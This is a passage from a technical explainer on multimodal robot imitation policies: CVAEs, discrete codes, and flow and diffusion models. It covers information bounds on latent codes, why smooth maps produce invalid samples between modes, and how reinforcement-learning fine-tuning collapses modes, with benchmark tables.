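Without the penalty, the encoder could place left-hand and right-hand walks at codes that the prior almost never produces, so the decoder would receive unfamiliar codes when the policy runs. With a large penalty, the encoder gives every action the same distribution, and the code carries no information. ACT, a 2023 method for two-armed robots that also made action chunks popular, uses a CVAE.

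The third method uses a finite list of codes. BeT, from 2022, sorts the demonstrated actions into clusters, predicts the probability of each cluster, and adds a learned correction to the centre of the cluster it draws. Its successor, VQ-BeT, learns the list with a neural network. The version that Datres and colleagues tested replaces the encoder's output with the nearest entry in one codebook and uses a second codebook to approximate the remainder. Two codebooks of 16 entries each give 256 combinations. When it generates actions, this version draws the entries uniformly, so it may pick a combination that rarely or never occurred in training.

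In 2025 and 2026, all three are mostly of historical interest or used as baselines. Lazzati and colleagues write that robot policies now usually use either a diffusion or flow model, or an autoregressive transformer, which samples an action as a series of tokens, each dependent on the ones before. They add that nearly every large-scale effort since ACT predicts chunks of actions. Explicit codes are still sometimes added to such policies, as in the fine-tuning method below.

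### How much information the code must carry

Datres and colleagues worked out how much a CVAE's code has to contain. Let M be the mode of the demonstrated action. The encoder learns about M only through the action A, so the code Z cannot contain more information about the mode than about the action. The decoder, in turn, sees only the code and the state S. If it reproduces the wrong mode with probability ρ, Fano's inequality, a standard result about guessing, limits how uncertain M can remain once Z is known. For K modes, this gives

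$$I(A;Z\mid S)\;\ge\;H(M\mid S)-H_b(\rho)-\rho\ln(K-1)$$

where H_b(ρ) = −ρ ln ρ − (1−ρ) ln(1−ρ). If the modes are equally likely and the decoder never errs, the right-hand side is ln K.

| Equally likely modes | Nats needed without errors | Nats needed with 10% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 1.39 | 0.95 |
| 16 | 2.77 | 2.18 |

The CVAE's penalty equals the mutual information between action and code, plus a non-negative term for the mismatch between the prior and the distribution of codes averaged over all actions. Separating K equally likely modes therefore adds at least β ln K to the loss. A policy that ignores the code has no penalty, and its loss is the error C of one compromise action. The best solution has a loss of at most C, so its code can carry at most C/β nats. For an error rate of at most 10%, the largest β that could work is C divided by the figure in the table's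 last column.

The experiments used artificial navigation tasks in a unit square, with 1,000 demonstrations per task. The policy takes one small image of the start, obstacles and goals as input and outputs a complete path of 60 points. Circle has two ways round the obstacles. Sequential has two left-or-right decisions in a row, which makes four modes. Radial leads from one start to 16 goals, and Corridor leads through 16 passages to one goal. A path succeeds if it hits nothing, ends near a valid endpoint and is at least 80% as long as the average demonstration.

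For Circle, C was 0.459, which allows a β of at most 1.25. For Sequential, it was 0.347 and the limit 0.365. Training lost the modes well below both limits:

| Task | β | Information about the mode (nats) | Wrong mode after encoding and decoding | Success with codes from the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0.001 | 0.69 | 0% | 77% |
| Circle | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.1% | 97% |
| Circle | 0.1 | 0.57 | 5% | 90% |
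| Circle | 0.31 | 0.11 | 31% | 17% |
| Circle | 0.62 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| Sequential | 0.001 | 1.39 | 0% | 92% |
| Sequential | 0.01 | 1.27 | 4% | 94% |
| Sequential | 0.02 | 0.86 | 22% | 73% |
| Sequential | 0.04 | 0 | 75% | 0% |

In the last row for each task, the wrong-mode rate is what random guessing would give. The first row for Circle has the opposite problem, with a penalty term of 2.63 nats although two modes need only 0.69, so the codes had probably drifted away from the prior.

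The theoretical limit is therefore too loose to set β by itself. Datres and colleagues suggest training once with a small β that keeps the modes, and recording the reconstruction error R and the penalty term D. Separating the modes no longer lowers the total loss once β exceeds (C − R)/D, and they recommend setting β to half that value. This gives 0.125 for Circle and 0.014 for Sequential, and both fit the results in the table.

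They also criticise ACT's default of β = 10 as likely to produce single-mode policies. Their sweep stops at about 5, so it does not test that value, and the effect of a given β depends on the units of the reconstruction error. But a rough calculation supports them. If actions run from −1 to 1 and the error is averaged over all the numbers in a chunk, a policy that always outputs zero has an error of at most 1. The latent code can then carry at most 0.1 nats at β = 10. With two equal modes, the decoder would pick the wrong one at least 28% of the time.

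Another option is to change the penalty so that only the codes for all actions together, rather than the codes for each action, must resemble the prior. Left-hand walks may then occupy one half of the prior and right-hand walks the other without penalty. However, a code drawn from the prior can fall at the border between the regions the decoder was trained on. Over the four navigation tasks, one such method produced valid paths for 72% of codes from the encoder but 57% of codes from the prior, compared with 65% and 61% for the ordinary CVAE. Training a separate flow model to draw the codes gave 70% and 64%.

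### Turning noise into actions

Diffusion and flow policies have no encoder, and the random input goes through a series of small changes until it becomes an action. In flow matching, each training example combines a demonstrated action a with Gaussian noise u at a random time t between 0 and 1:

$$a_t=(1-t)\,u+t\,a$$

A flow policy trains a network v with squared error to predict the direction a − u from a_t, t and the state s. To act, the robot draws noise u and follows the predicted directions from t = 0 to t = 1. A diffusion policy learns to recover the clean action from a noisy one and removes the noise in steps. If the steps are deterministic, the state and the starting noise determine the action in both cases, so each policy is a function a = G(s, u).

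Training with squared error makes a regression policy average, and the flow network averages too, but over directions and not over actions. Suppose the demonstrators pass the pillar at exactly +1 m or −1 m, half on each side. The best prediction at position x and time t is

$$v(x,t)=\frac{\tanh\!\big(t\,x/(1-t)^2\big)-x}{1-t}$$

At t = 0 this is −x, which points at the centre of the pillar, because the noise gives no information about which side to take. As t grows, the tanh term approaches +1 for any x to the right of the centre and −1 for any x to the left, so these points end at +1 m and −1 m respectively. Only noise of exactly zero stays in the middle, and that has probability zero.

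The function G also encodes how often people choose each side. If 27% of walkers go left, G maps noise below −0.61 to the left and the rest to the right, because 27% of a standard Gaussian lies below that value. This requires neither a cost function nor a partition function.

Flow policies are slower to run. Datres and colleagues found that their flow policy, which takes ten steps per chunk, produced an average of 6 chunks per second across five benchmark settings, compared with 32 for the CVAE and 34 for regression.

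### Smooth maps and invalid samples

The exact function for the pillar jumps from one side to the other at a single point. If each group has a spread of 0.1 m, the jump is not quite vertical, but the slope at its centre is about 5 × 10²⁰. A neural network produces something gentler, and all the noise that falls on the slope becomes a path into the pillar. For an even split and a pillar 1 m wide, the steepest slope L determines the smallest possible share of collisions:

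| Steepest slope (metres per unit of noise) | Samples that hit the pillar, at least |
|---|---|
| 1 | 38% |
| 10 | 4% |
| 100 | 0.4% |

A map with a slope of 1 everywhere returns the noise unchanged, which is almost the single Gaussian fitted earlier. An uneven split between the behaviours is easier to produce, because the jump between them falls where noise values are rarer. With a 95-to-5 split and a slope of 10, about 1% of samples would collide.

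Datres and colleagues prove a version of this trade-off for any number of modes and noise of any dimension. Let N be the number of modes that the policy produces with a probability above τ, Δ the smallest distance between two modes, and B the probability of an action that belongs to no mode. Then

$$L\,B\;\ge\;(N-1)\,\frac{\Delta}{2}\,\varphi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\tau)\big)$$

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of a standard Gaussian. The proof looks at the sets of noise that lead to each mode. Two of these sets must lie at least Δ/L apart, since G cannot cover the distance between modes any faster, and a theorem about Gaussian volumes gives the least probability that fits in the gaps. The noise in the gaps produces the invalid actions, which they call the bridge.

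They also prove a limit on N alone, but with τ = 1% it allows 545 further modes for each unit of L/Δ, far more than any of their tasks contains. The restriction on invalid samples is the one that matters in practice. Setting B and τ to 1% in the formula above gives the steepness that each navigation task requires. The table compares it with the steepness measured in the flow policy.

| Task | Modes | L/Δ required | L/Δ measured | Success |
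|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 2 | 1.3 | 7.9 | 100% |
| Sequential | 4 | 4.0 | 17.7 | 99% |
| Radial | 16 | 20 | 2.6 | 47% |
| Corridor | 16 | 20 | 1.7 | 41% |

To measure L, they took pairs of noise samples that led to different modes, moved between them in 100 small steps, and recorded how fast the path changed where it switched modes. Nearly every intermediate point gave a valid path on Circle and Sequential, but only about half did on the two 16-mode tasks. The measured value is a lower bound on L, because the path may change faster somewhere off the lines they checked. There were only four tasks, and the two 16-mode tasks differ from the others in more than steepness. Still, the results agree with the theory. The same limit applies to the decoder of a CVAE, and to any policy deliberately made smoother to stabilise training.

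### Seven generative policies on four tasks

Datres and colleagues trained a regression policy and seven generative ones on the navigation tasks. The success rates are averages over three training runs.

| Policy | Circle | Sequential | Corridor | Radial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CVAE | 96% | 94% | 47% | 48% |
| Codes matched to the prior only on average (MMD) | 92% | 94% | 40% | 34% |
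| Codes matched to the prior only on average (Sinkhorn) | 88% | 93% | 43% | 47% |
| Discrete codes | 57% | 67% | 52% | 52% |
| Codes drawn by a flow model | 100% | 96% | 48% | 46% |
| Flow on actions | 94% | 91% | 44% | 49% |
| Diffusion on actions | 100% | 89% | 41% | 44% |

Regression always output a path between the modes and never succeeded. The generative policies all did much better, but their average success rates across the two 16-mode tasks were only 37% to 52%. The discrete codes did best on those two tasks and worst on the easy ones, where some training runs collapsed.

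Mode coverage hardly reflects these failures. The generative policies covered at least 94% of the modes on Corridor and Radial, but a mode counts as covered if at least one of 200 attempts follows it successfully. A policy that succeeds 45% of the time and spreads its successes evenly over 16 modes has about 90 successes and only a 0.3% chance of missing any given mode. A policy can therefore have high coverage and still crash more often than not, so a designer also needs to know its success rate.

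The tasks are also less forgiving than most robot tasks because the policy generates a whole path from a single observation and cannot correct it, so any invalid sample counts as a failure.

### How fine-tuning erases modes

Engineers often fine-tune a cloned policy with reinforcement learning, which changes the policy to increase a reward they specify. If the policy follows mode k with probability p_k and earns an average reward of R_k there, its overall average reward is Σ p_k R_k, which is highest when all the probability is on the best mode. Even a small difference between modes can favour one of them. With a common discount of 1% per step, a reward of 1 at the goal is reduced to 0.366 after 100 steps and 0.331 after 110, so fine-tuning favours the shorter route although both reach the goal.

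Longhini, Emukpere and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies*, measured this loss on simulated robots and proposed a remedy. They report four quantities:

- the overall success rate;
- the success rate of each mode, averaged over the modes;
- the number of modes in which at least 80% of attempts succeed;
- the entropy of the modes that the robot follows, where 0 means a single mode and 1 an even spread.

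A policy can have a high overall success rate even if it has collapsed to one mode. On ANYmal, a four-legged robot with four modes, one standard method ended with 100% overall success but solved only one mode, so its success rate averaged over the modes was 25% and its entropy was 0.

Their remedy leaves the pre-trained diffusion policy as it is and trains a second network to choose its noise. This steering network receives the state and a code, drawn once per run, so it can turn noise that would otherwise change at every step into one consistent behaviour. A third network, q, guesses the code z from the states the robot visits. The steering network earns the reward

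$$r=r_{\text{task}}+\lambda\big(\ln q(z\mid s)-\ln p(z)\big)$$

where λ sets the importance of keeping behaviours distinguishable. The second part is the same lower bound that InfoGAIL uses, applied to a policy that already contains the modes. Training starts without the task reward, so that the codes settle on different behaviours before the robot has any reason to prefer one. The same reward can also regulate two other kinds of fine-tuning, one that changes the diffusion policy itself and one that adds small corrections to its actions.

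To check the measure, Longhini and colleagues trained policies on data with one, two and four modes. The estimated information was 0.00, 0.58 and 1.06 nats, respectively. The upper limit for K modes is ln K, which gives 0, 0.69 and 1.39 nats.

The next table gives the number of modes solved in at least 80% of attempts, averaged over three runs. Ranges span the results of the different fine-tuning methods.

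| Task | Modes | Before fine-tuning | Standard fine-tuning | With the added reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Lift | 2 | 0 | 0.7 to 1 | 1 to 2 |
| Avoid | 24 | 20 | 1 to 6.3 | 7.3 to 10 |
| ANYmal | 4 | 0 | 1 to 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Franka Kitchen | 24 | 0 | 0.7 to 1 | 2.3 |

A policy could have several modes and still get a zero before fine-tuning. On Lift, it tried both modes about equally often but succeeded only 14% of the time. The loss of modes is clearest on Avoid, because the cloned policy already solved 20 of the 24 routes round the obstacles. Standard fine-tuning raised its success rate from 94% to between 98% and 100%, but left at most about six routes. Longhini and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning favoured shorter routes.

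The remedy only partly works. On Avoid it kept at most half of the original routes. On Lift it preserved the second mode when fine-tuning added corrections, but not when fine-tuning changed the diffusion policy directly. On Franka Kitchen its success rate was 82%, while three of the four standard methods reached 99% or 100% with only one mode. In a simple two-dimensional test it cut the steering method's success rate from 100% to 33%. On ANYmal, two general bonuses for varied or novel behaviour did not help preserve the modes, and each left only one of four.

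Designers still have to choose how many codes to allow. Longhini and colleagues used 4 for ANYmal and 64 for Franka Kitchen, and they computed their metrics using the true modes, which they knew from the simulator. With recordings of people, someone would have to decide what the modes are before computing these metrics.

### A mode without a reason

None of these policies yields a cost function. A code is an arbitrary number, and users usually find out what it does by running the policy with it. Yang's program makes this fairly easy, since a user can set the mode directly. In Franka Kitchen, the first subtask matched the chosen mode in 95% of the successful runs he checked. But the success rate ranged from 7% for the worst mode to 84% for the best, so the policy can't necessarily carry out every mode in the demonstrations.

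The code doesn't capture why people behaved as they did either. A policy learns the same two codes from identical tracks past the pillar, whatever the walkers' reasons were. If a barrier then closed the left side, the policy would have no cost function for comparing the remaining options. Unless the demonstrations included such barriers, it might still go left half the time.

Sampling several paths and checking them for collisions can make up for some of this. If a policy produces valid paths 45% of the time, as on the 16-mode tasks, a robot that draws five paths and discards those that hit something has at least one valid path 95% of the time. The collision check and any rule for choosing among the valid paths have to come from outside the policy.

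One can also fit a cost function to the trajectories that each code produces, much as Mone and colleagues did with their clusters of robot behaviour. The fitted function can encode a way of moving as if it were a goal, as happened with the elbow of their reaching arm.
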